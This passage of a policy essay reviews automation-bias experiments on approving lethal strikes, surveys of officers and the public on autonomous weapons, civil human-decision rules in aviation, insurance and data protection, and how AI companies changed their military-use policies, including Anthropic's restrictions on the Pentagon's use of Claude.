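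American policy has been moving away from keeping such evidence. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while cutting civilian protection staff, and developed an AI assistant to speed up their work. Foreign Policy In Focus points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after a strike that kills many civilians. As Liang summarises it, the record-keeping duty in the Senate's draft defence bill applies to weapons, so it might not cover a program like Maven, which gives recommendations to an officer before anything fires.

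## Experiments and surveys on people who must approve force

Researchers can seldom tell from wartime records whether an officer would have caught a bad recommendation. They can test this in experiments, where they decide beforehand which recommendations will be wrong. These experiments are limited because participants' mistakes don't kill anyone, and most participants have been students, cadets or members of the public.

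### When people cannot check the machine

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) built a simulated drone mission with 12 rounds for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each round the participant saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. The instructions included a reminder that a mistake could kill children.

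The experiment involved 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, the laboratory group reversed their identifications in 58% of cases and the online group in 67%. Both groups almost always kept their answers when it agreed. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 54% in the rounds where the robot disagreed. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. With the plain machine, people still reversed their answers 65% of the time.

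The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own answers, they could not look at the marked images again, and nobody told them how they or the robot had done in earlier rounds. Those who changed their minds had been less confident than those who did not. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a better judge is sensible, but they were wrong to assume that the robot was one. An officer who receives a name from a targeting program without seeing the intelligence behind it is in a similar position.

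Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers and police officers in more realistic and stressful conditions.

### When people can see for themselves

People seem to defer to a machine much less when they can check its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from a few visible features. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

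The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. They counted changed answers whether the advice was right or wrong, so these figures measure the AI's influence, not how often it misled people.

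Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk of following wrong advice, because the AI was correct in many of those rounds. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

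Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44% to 45% of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The figure probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so their analysis appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves.

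The cadets' advantage may not come from military training. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they were already better at recognising the aircraft. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they do not claim to have proved that training caused it.

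An Australian experiment in 2024 found even less deference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, put 81 officer cadets in charge of a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, some of them incorrect. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

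The cadets made many mistakes without the machine's help. If the estimates come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer footage of one scene, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% when the person carried a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken simulated killings, but the cadets seem to have relied on their own reading of the footage. The researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong, which may partly explain this. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

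### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of an AI targeting system's interface and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias.

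This is good evidence that military personnel don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to an officer's, but weaker evidence that they judge recommendations well. Suppose a participant approves 70% of the strikes that officers recommend and 60% of those the AI recommends (invented figures). The participant is averse to AI, but may still be unable to tell a sound AI recommendation from a bad one. The effect of detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. They also made people less averse to the AI, which is an improvement only if the extra strikes they approve are sound.

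The Israeli experiments do not disprove the accounts of 20-second approvals in Gaza. An officer who privately distrusts a program may still approve its recommendations if the army has endorsed them, as it reportedly had endorsed Lavender's. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. If so, commanders made the decisive judgement when they chose how much error to accept across the whole list, before an officer looked at any name.

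### Time, training and who answers for a mistake

Time pressure matters most to how long a human-judgement requirement lasts, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn gave people 10 seconds to identify an aircraft in some rounds and 7 seconds in harder ones. After AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase may have had little to do with the shorter time. Horowitz and Kahn consider earlier research to have established that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. A more useful test for targeting would show officers the same evidence for 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes and count the errors they caught.

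Officers who reject more of the targets they review can still approve more strikes if AI proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky compares a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved every target from the human process and only half of those from the AI, they would still approve about 90 times as many strikes with the AI. He says armed forces have often spared lawful targets because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all, and he worries about losing that restraint. Careful approval of each target would not restore it.

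People also find rare errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The robot in the drone simulation disagreed at random, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. Militaries would soon stop using a real targeting program that performed so badly. Officers who have seen a program get hundreds of cases right in a row may therefore make more errors than the cadets did.

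Training seems to help if it teaches people when to trust a machine. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, AI or human, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. This made little difference to the younger civilians. But training can also do harm, as it did when the army taught Patriot crews to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers and would not show up as an individual's bias.

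A common proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a program for planning healthy meals. Their own results give reason for caution, because participants in the drone simulation committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably works better if the person can go back to the evidence and find out who is right.

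Even so, having officers write down their own assessment before opening the recommendation would leave a useful record. Investigators could count how often the recommendation changed officers' minds and check whether the changes were improvements. Officers would need time and access to the underlying intelligence, but these are the things an army in a hurry is most likely to give up.

The evidence on accountability is mostly theoretical. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly because they can share the blame with it, but they did not test for it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make an officer inclined to refuse a doubtful strike. However, the Pentagon's recent counter-drone guidance gives officials a reason to approve requests to use counter-drone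 weapons, because it directs them to record a refusal as a risk.

### What the simulations leave out

The West Point survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes. An officer in a war may review targets every day for months, short of sleep, after colleagues have died and with a commander waiting for the list. Whether these conditions would make officers rely on the machine more or less is hard to predict. Exhausted people may accept whatever it recommends, but frightened people may ignore correct information from a machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

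Students and cadets also lack the experience that might help an officer notice an odd recommendation, and the habits that might stop an officer from examining it. Cadets and members of the public cannot lose a promotion by rejecting too many targets in a survey. An experiment with individuals cannot reproduce a headquarters, where an officer may approve a target believing that the lawyer has checked it, while the lawyer assumes that an analyst has.

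Participants in these experiments could see the recommendation and refuse it. War on the Rocks warns that AI-assisted work can instead narrow the choices before a commander knows there was a choice. If software puts 50 targets at the top of a list of 500, the commander may examine all 50 carefully and never see the evidence that a different kind of operation would have been better. Tests of automation bias do not measure this problem, because the commander has no bad advice to reject.

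### How many wrong targets get through

A reviewer's success rate means little without the machine's error rate and the number of targets it recommends. In this invented example, reviewers either approve everything, catch a fifth of the wrong targets, or catch four fifths of them.

| Targets recommended | Wrong targets among them | Share of wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
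| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 20% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 20% | 80 |

The 10% error rate matches the one reported for Lavender. At that rate, hasty reviewers approve 80 wrong targets and careful reviewers approve 20. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, even hasty reviewers approve only 8. Improving the machine can therefore protect more people than improving the review. But if the army then attacks ten times as many targets, hasty reviewers again approve 80 wrong ones.

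The improvement also makes the reviewers' job duller. At 20 seconds a case, an officer would see a wrong target about every three minutes on average with the first machine, and about every 33 minutes with the second. Nothing would mark that case as different from the 99 others.

Careful reviewers also reject some valid targets. Suppose those who catch 80% of the wrong targets also reject 10% of the right ones. They would stop 80 wrong attacks and lose 90 valid targets with the first machine, but stop 8 wrong attacks and lose 99 valid targets with the second. The reviewers are as good as before, but a commander who counts missed targets now has a much stronger argument for removing them, even though one of the 8 wrong attacks they stop might have been on a school.

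### What officers think of AI

American officers do not appear eager to hand over their decisions to AI. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a nearly equal power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness, and regulatory oversight. Each officer rated nine scenarios that combined such features at random, so Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one. The survey had nearly 100 usable responses, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, and Lushenko warns against sweeping generalisations from it.

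In October 2023, Lushenko ran an experiment on AI used in strategic decisions with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that the officers' trust again depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

If oversight makes officers trust a weapon more, they have a practical reason to keep that oversight, which supports Horowitz's claim that commanders dislike losing control. But effectiveness also affected their trust, and oversight and effectiveness may conflict when a weapon works better without waiting for approval. These surveys also measure what officers think when they have time to consider a scenario, and an officer who sincerely wants oversight can still approve a list too quickly.

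Participants' descriptions of their own behaviour are also weak evidence, because people who rely too much on a machine may not notice that they are doing so. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none who received its advice reported following it blindly.

### What the public thinks, and the effect of a rival

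Surveys have generally found public unease about fully autonomous weapons. In a 2018 Ipsos poll of 28 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and cited in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 61% of respondents opposed their use. A 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones. The same review describes a 2024 Japanese study that found growing acceptance.

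More recent survey results depend heavily on the question asked. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, published a February poll of 1,976 American adults in which only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons. Another 49% supported research on them without deployment. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found more tolerance in a January survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

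The two surveys contradict each other less than they appear to, because their questions differed. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system, which people may find easier to accept than a weapon that searches for people to attack. ITIF also offered the option of research without deployment, which attracted people who might otherwise have expressed weak support. Both surveys suggest that the public wants a person to keep some control over lethal force, although many people would accept exceptions.

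Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of people's views on autonomous weapons depends on whether they hold a moral conviction about the technology or are more concerned with its results. In an American survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. Opposition based on errors could fade as the weapons improve, but people who think a machine should never decide to kill would have no such reason to change their minds.

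Support for autonomous weapons also rises when people have a military reason to want them. In earlier experiments, described in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became more favourable if the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. Jungherr and colleagues cite other research linking perceived competition and an adversary's behaviour to greater support for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. The two-state game would predict this if voters reason as governments do.

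The type of enemy seems to matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The type of opponent had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons, whereas information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects across the four countries. But both opponents were dangerous, and the comparison did not test whether support changes when an opponent stops requiring human approval.

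In their own survey of people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, Jungherr and colleagues found weak evidence that rivalry increases support for military AI. Their estimates imply that support is about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale among people with no trust in Russia than among those with complete trust. People who saw more risks in AI also supported its military use slightly more. This may be because they fear that other states will develop it anyway, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot confirm that.

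News that Russia has taken people out of its strike decisions is much more specific than distrust of Russia, and might move opinion further. Researchers could test this directly by telling one group of respondents that a rival had dropped human approval and another that it had kept it, then asking both whether their own country should keep the rule. A third group could usefully be told only that the rival had been accused of dropping it, since that is usually all that anyone outside the rival's armed forces knows.

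## Civil safety rules that require a human decision

Some civil rules also require a person to make a decision that a machine could make faster, or an independent official to make one that a company would rather make itself. The pressure on these rules comes from cost and delay, and outsiders can often find out what happened to them. Five cases from aviation, health insurance and data protection have had very different outcomes from one another.

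### Two pilots in an airliner

According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, European rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airliners once also carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, but automation replaced them one by one. In 1981, despite years of opposition from pilots' unions, an American presidential task force accepted that two people could safely fly the next generation of jets.

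Manufacturers now want to leave one pilot alone at the controls for part of the flight. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations". Both pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one would sleep for about two hours while the other flew with the autopilot on. Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. Under the proposal, an airline might need only two.

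EASA will allow the change only if it is at least as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. It commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, who reviewed research, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They identified several problems:

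- Pilots check each other's work, and nobody has found a substitute for this when one is asleep. In the simulator, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.
- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to an earlier simulation. Sensors are less reliable, especially if the pilot is confused or unwell but still conscious.
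- People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure kept the woken pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most crews had difficulty obeying it when something went wrong, particularly if the sleeper was the captain.

The researchers could not judge how well some of the systems meant to help a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. The study therefore does not prove that one pilot is unsafe. But the manufacturers had to prove that the change was safe, so the missing information counted against the change. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone guidance, by contrast, the burden falls on officials who refuse.

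The savings may also be smaller than they appear. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the safety rule that limits the length of crews' shifts, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, before the study appeared. The American pilots' union, ALPA, credits itself with part of the delay. Its president said that talk of flying an Airbus A350 with a reduced crew by 2026 had stalled after "sustained advocacy" (ALPA, 2025). The unions made the proposal harder to adopt quietly, but the unsolved technical problems alone might have been enough to stop it.

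The rule has survived so far, but EASA still has a rulemaking task to find a safe way to introduce one-pilot cruising. AIN (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends flying large airliners with only one pilot. In December 2026, unions of cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers joined the pilots' campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

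### A two-pilot waiver that lasted 42 years

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept a two-pilot rule for some small business jets but exempted many of the people who flew them. In 1984 it let Cessna operate certain Citation jets with one pilot, although it had certified them for two. When critics raised safety concerns, the FAA answered that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and that the exemption would save operators money and produce useful data. The critics therefore had to show that the change was dangerous, whereas EASA expects manufacturers to show that their changes are safe.

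The FAA later gave exemptions to training companies, which could then clear individual pilots to fly alone. The companies had no further contact with these pilots, who might not learn that an exemption had ended. In 2024 the FAA heard that some companies were using other companies' exemptions, and began a thorough review. It found incomplete records, training on the wrong equipment, and examiners who had falsified checks, according to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). In one category, 13 of 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or could not renew it.

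The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations designed for a single pilot. One of these jets crashed in May 2025, killing six people. An examiner had improperly checked its pilot six months earlier, but investigators have not yet determined the cause. In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end the exemptions.

The accident comparison is limited because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown. If the exempted jets each flew twice as many hours, they could have twice the accident rate without being more dangerous per hour. Industry groups have questioned the data and asked for a pause. Within a month, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he was open to restoring single-pilot flying if extra training and aircraft modifications made it equally safe (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation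 Single-Pilot Path*).

The exemption is a useful parallel to the waivers in Directive 3000.09. The FAA published its conditions and had the power to inspect the training companies, yet it took four decades to discover how widely they were breaking those conditions. A waiver with an expiry date gives officials an occasion to check compliance before renewing it, but doesn't ensure that they will.

### Boeing's authority to approve its own aircraft

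The FAA does not have enough staff to examine every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates some approvals to manufacturers. At Boeing, designated employees in a separate unit "act with FAA authority", according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. People still make the decisions, but they work for the company that wants to sell the aircraft. Boeing gets quicker approvals and the FAA needs fewer engineers, so both have a reason to want more delegation.

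Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new jet had software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and the FAA left much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

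In 2020 a House committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, and that some of Boeing's authorised employees had failed to pass on important information. Congress had encouraged more delegation in a law passed weeks before the first crash, but in December 2020 it strengthened the FAA's control over the people who hold delegated authority and over approvals of critical systems.

The FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. A certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate, but the MAX had crashed because of its design. Issuing the certificates itself did not let the FAA catch every production fault either. In January 2024, after the FAA had been doing so for four years, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts.

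Boeing has since regained this power in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Inspectors found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, so on 20 July 2026 the FAA returned the power for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. Airways notes that the decision does not let Boeing certify the designs of these aircraft again.

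Alternating the weeks was a sensible test, and armed forces could copy it by having an independent officer review a share of the targets a unit normally approves itself. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and eight months is too short to reveal rare faults. The results show that Boeing can do this job under close supervision, though it is less certain that the company will do it equally well once the FAA is watching less closely.

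### Doctors who denied insurance claims in bulk

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months while spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna used a program called PXDX to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. If a claim was for anything else, the program marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor, who could sign a batch of denials without opening a patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

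At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PXDX system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Before PXDX, Cigna often paid small claims without review because a review cost more than the bill. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its staff, considering the change in 2014, estimated that it would produce 17,800 more denials a year, save about $2.4 million and annoy customers.

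Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it denied nobody care because reviews happened after treatment. The company also disputed that its doctors refused claims without examining them, but former doctors and internal spreadsheets supported that account. Cigna would not answer detailed questions. A former official said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea even though its creators thought it might be in a "legal gray zone".

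Patients had little chance of discovering this because denial letters carried a doctor's name, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The share is even lower for some plans nationally. Rogin reported for PBS that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. One patient who persisted, himself a doctor, took seven months to get an independent reviewer, who found that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

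Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 bills of $350 each, 5% of the patients appeal, and all of them win. The insurer saves $35,000, then pays back $1,750. Unless regulators or courts add a penalty, careful review costs the insurer more than its mistakes do.

Publicity brought outside scrutiny. In May 2023 a House committee asked Cigna for documents, and several state and federal regulators were also examining the practice, ProPublica reported. The committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all refusals. Two Cigna members also sued in California, arguing that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state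 rules require, according to The Hospitalist.

States then began to spell out what a review involves. A California law in force since January 2025 bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a qualified professional to consider the patient's clinical history. The state's medical association sponsored it. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. Both laws are harder to satisfy with a click than a rule that requires only a doctor's approval. But most Americans insured through a large employer have plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

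### Automated decisions about people

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law has largely prohibited companies and public bodies from making decisions by computer alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. It has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Lenders, recruiters and insurers would gain from a looser rule because they could handle more applications with fewer staff.

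The word "solely" in Article 22 created a loophole, since a company could add an employee who nearly always accepted the computer's answer. In December 2023 the European Union's top court narrowed that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This went further than CSIS's proposal for the American weapons directive, because the ruling can apply even when a person at the bank makes the final decision.

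Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union, but new rulings by the European court no longer bind British judges. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The government called the result a "more permissive framework", according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. Slaughter and May explain that stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

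The new British wording is stronger against nominal approval than the old. It treats a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement", so a company can't avoid the rules by having a clerk click through a list. But a company that admits its decision is automated can now usually go ahead. It must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to step in. This moves human judgement from before the decision to after it, and only if someone asks.

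Judging by the insurance figures, people might seldom ask for a human review. Suppose a lender's computer rejects 10,000 people by mistake. If 5% of them challenge the decision, a person reviews 500 of the mistakes, but if only 0.2% do, a person reviews 20. Challenges to loan decisions may be more common than insurance appeals, especially if the lender makes them easy, but the safeguard will always miss people who do not realise that the computer made a mistake.

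Britain's data protection regulator welcomed the reform and its safeguards, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, and opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. The regulator's definition of meaningful human involvement will matter a good deal, because companies that want to avoid even the lighter duties still have a reason to put a person nominally in charge.

### Why some of the rules held better

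| Rule | Independent inspection | How visible a failure is | Cost of failure to whoever gains from a weaker rule | Organised profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots in airliners | Regulators must approve any change in advance | Very: a crash is public and investigators publish the cause | High for airlines and manufacturers | Strong pilots' unions |
| FAA approval of Boeing aircraft | The FAA, which relied partly on Boeing's employees | Low until an aircraft fails, then very high | Very high after the crashes | Engineers, but the ones with delegated authority worked for Boeing |
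| A doctor's review of insurance denials | State regulators, and outside reviewers if a patient persists | Low: each patient sees one letter | Often little more than the unpaid bill | Doctors, but the ones who signed worked for Cigna |
| Human involvement in decisions about people | Data regulators and courts, often after a complaint | Low: people may not know why they were refused | Possible fines and compensation | None that covers all these decisions |

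The two-pilot rule for airliners scores well in every column and has changed least. There are too few cases to tell which column matters most. The Citation exemptions suggest that inspection is necessary but can fail for decades if nobody checks the records. Boeing's history suggests that the severe consequences of a failure make governments react afterwards, but don't prevent mistakes by people who don't expect to fail.

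Organised professions helped most when their members had their own reasons to defend the rule. Airline pilots protect their jobs and their lives by keeping a second pilot in the cockpit. The doctors' association that supported California's law represented doctors whose treatment decisions insurers were overruling. Cigna's own doctors, however, received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled, and had little to gain by slowing down. An officer who approves targets is closer to their position, because officers have no union to defend a slower procedure and a superior can compare how quickly they work.

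### Why war is harder

European airlines compete fiercely, but an airline that keeps two pilots does not have to fear that a European rival will fly with one, because the same regulator covers both. In the two-state game, such a regulator removes the temptation to drop the rule first, because doing so becomes illegal and usually detectable. Rival armed forces have no comparable regulator, and governments at the United Nations talks could not agree on whether their future rules would be binding.

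Civil regulators can also take a system out of service without putting lives at risk. When the MAX proved dangerous, airlines parked it for months and flew other aircraft, and passengers were delayed. A commander under missile attack cannot shut down the air defences while engineers examine them. The limits on Patriot batteries in 2003 came during a lull in Iraqi missile fire.

Airline safety also depends on public evidence from millions of similar flights, in which nobody is normally trying to make the equipment fail. An enemy will look for weaknesses in an autonomous weapon and change tactics after each battle, so even a long safety record may be a poor guide to the next battle. The record may also be secret. The FAA could read the Citation training files and publish what it found, but the Pentagon has not released its findings on the Minab school strike.

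These differences suggest that the airliner rule is too optimistic a guide to how long a military rule would last. The Cigna case is also a warning, because the doctors' review was reduced to signing even though no enemy threatened the company, the doctors could have taken longer without anyone dying, and the law remained in force throughout.

Britain's new data law may be the closest civil parallel to military rivalry, because Britain and the European Union no longer share a legislature or a court. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* includes the law in the most material divergence from European data protection since Brexit, and Freshfields says it opens "new strategic opportunities for businesses". The European Union keeps some influence, since it lets companies send personal data freely to Britain only while it considers British protection essentially equivalent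 to its own. But the European Union also faces pressure to loosen the rule. In November 2025, before Britain's change had taken effect, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clearer when companies may rely on automated decisions.

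## Rules for deploying AI: company policies, contracts and approval prompts

AI companies also limit what customers may do with their products, and some of those limits require a person to stay in control of lethal force. A company can change such a rule without a vote or a treaty meeting, and it has a commercial reason to do so if a competitor sells a similar product without the rule.

### How OpenAI and Google loosened their policies

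Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited customers from using its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted those words, but still forbade customers to use its products to develop weapons or harm people. The company said some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

In 2018, employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google promised that year not to pursue weapons or other technology mainly meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It withdrew the promise on 4 February 2025, less than seven years later. Google openly gave rivalry as a reason, whereas OpenAI had justified its change by the value of the work. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president,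 cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead.

Google's 2025 principles commit the company to "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. OpenAI's general usage policy of October 2025 bars customers from using its products to develop, buy or use weapons, or to automate high-stakes national security decisions without human review. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has separate terms.

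Both of the old rules banned whole kinds of military work, much as the landmine treaty bans a weapon, and neither required human judgement. The newer rules allow more of that work and call for some human oversight of it.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Much of the public record of their later dispute with Anthropic is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

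Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

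The limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the department used Claude. The limits also left room for nominal human approval, since an officer who accepted Claude's recommendation after a few seconds would probably not have counted as conducting autonomous warfare.

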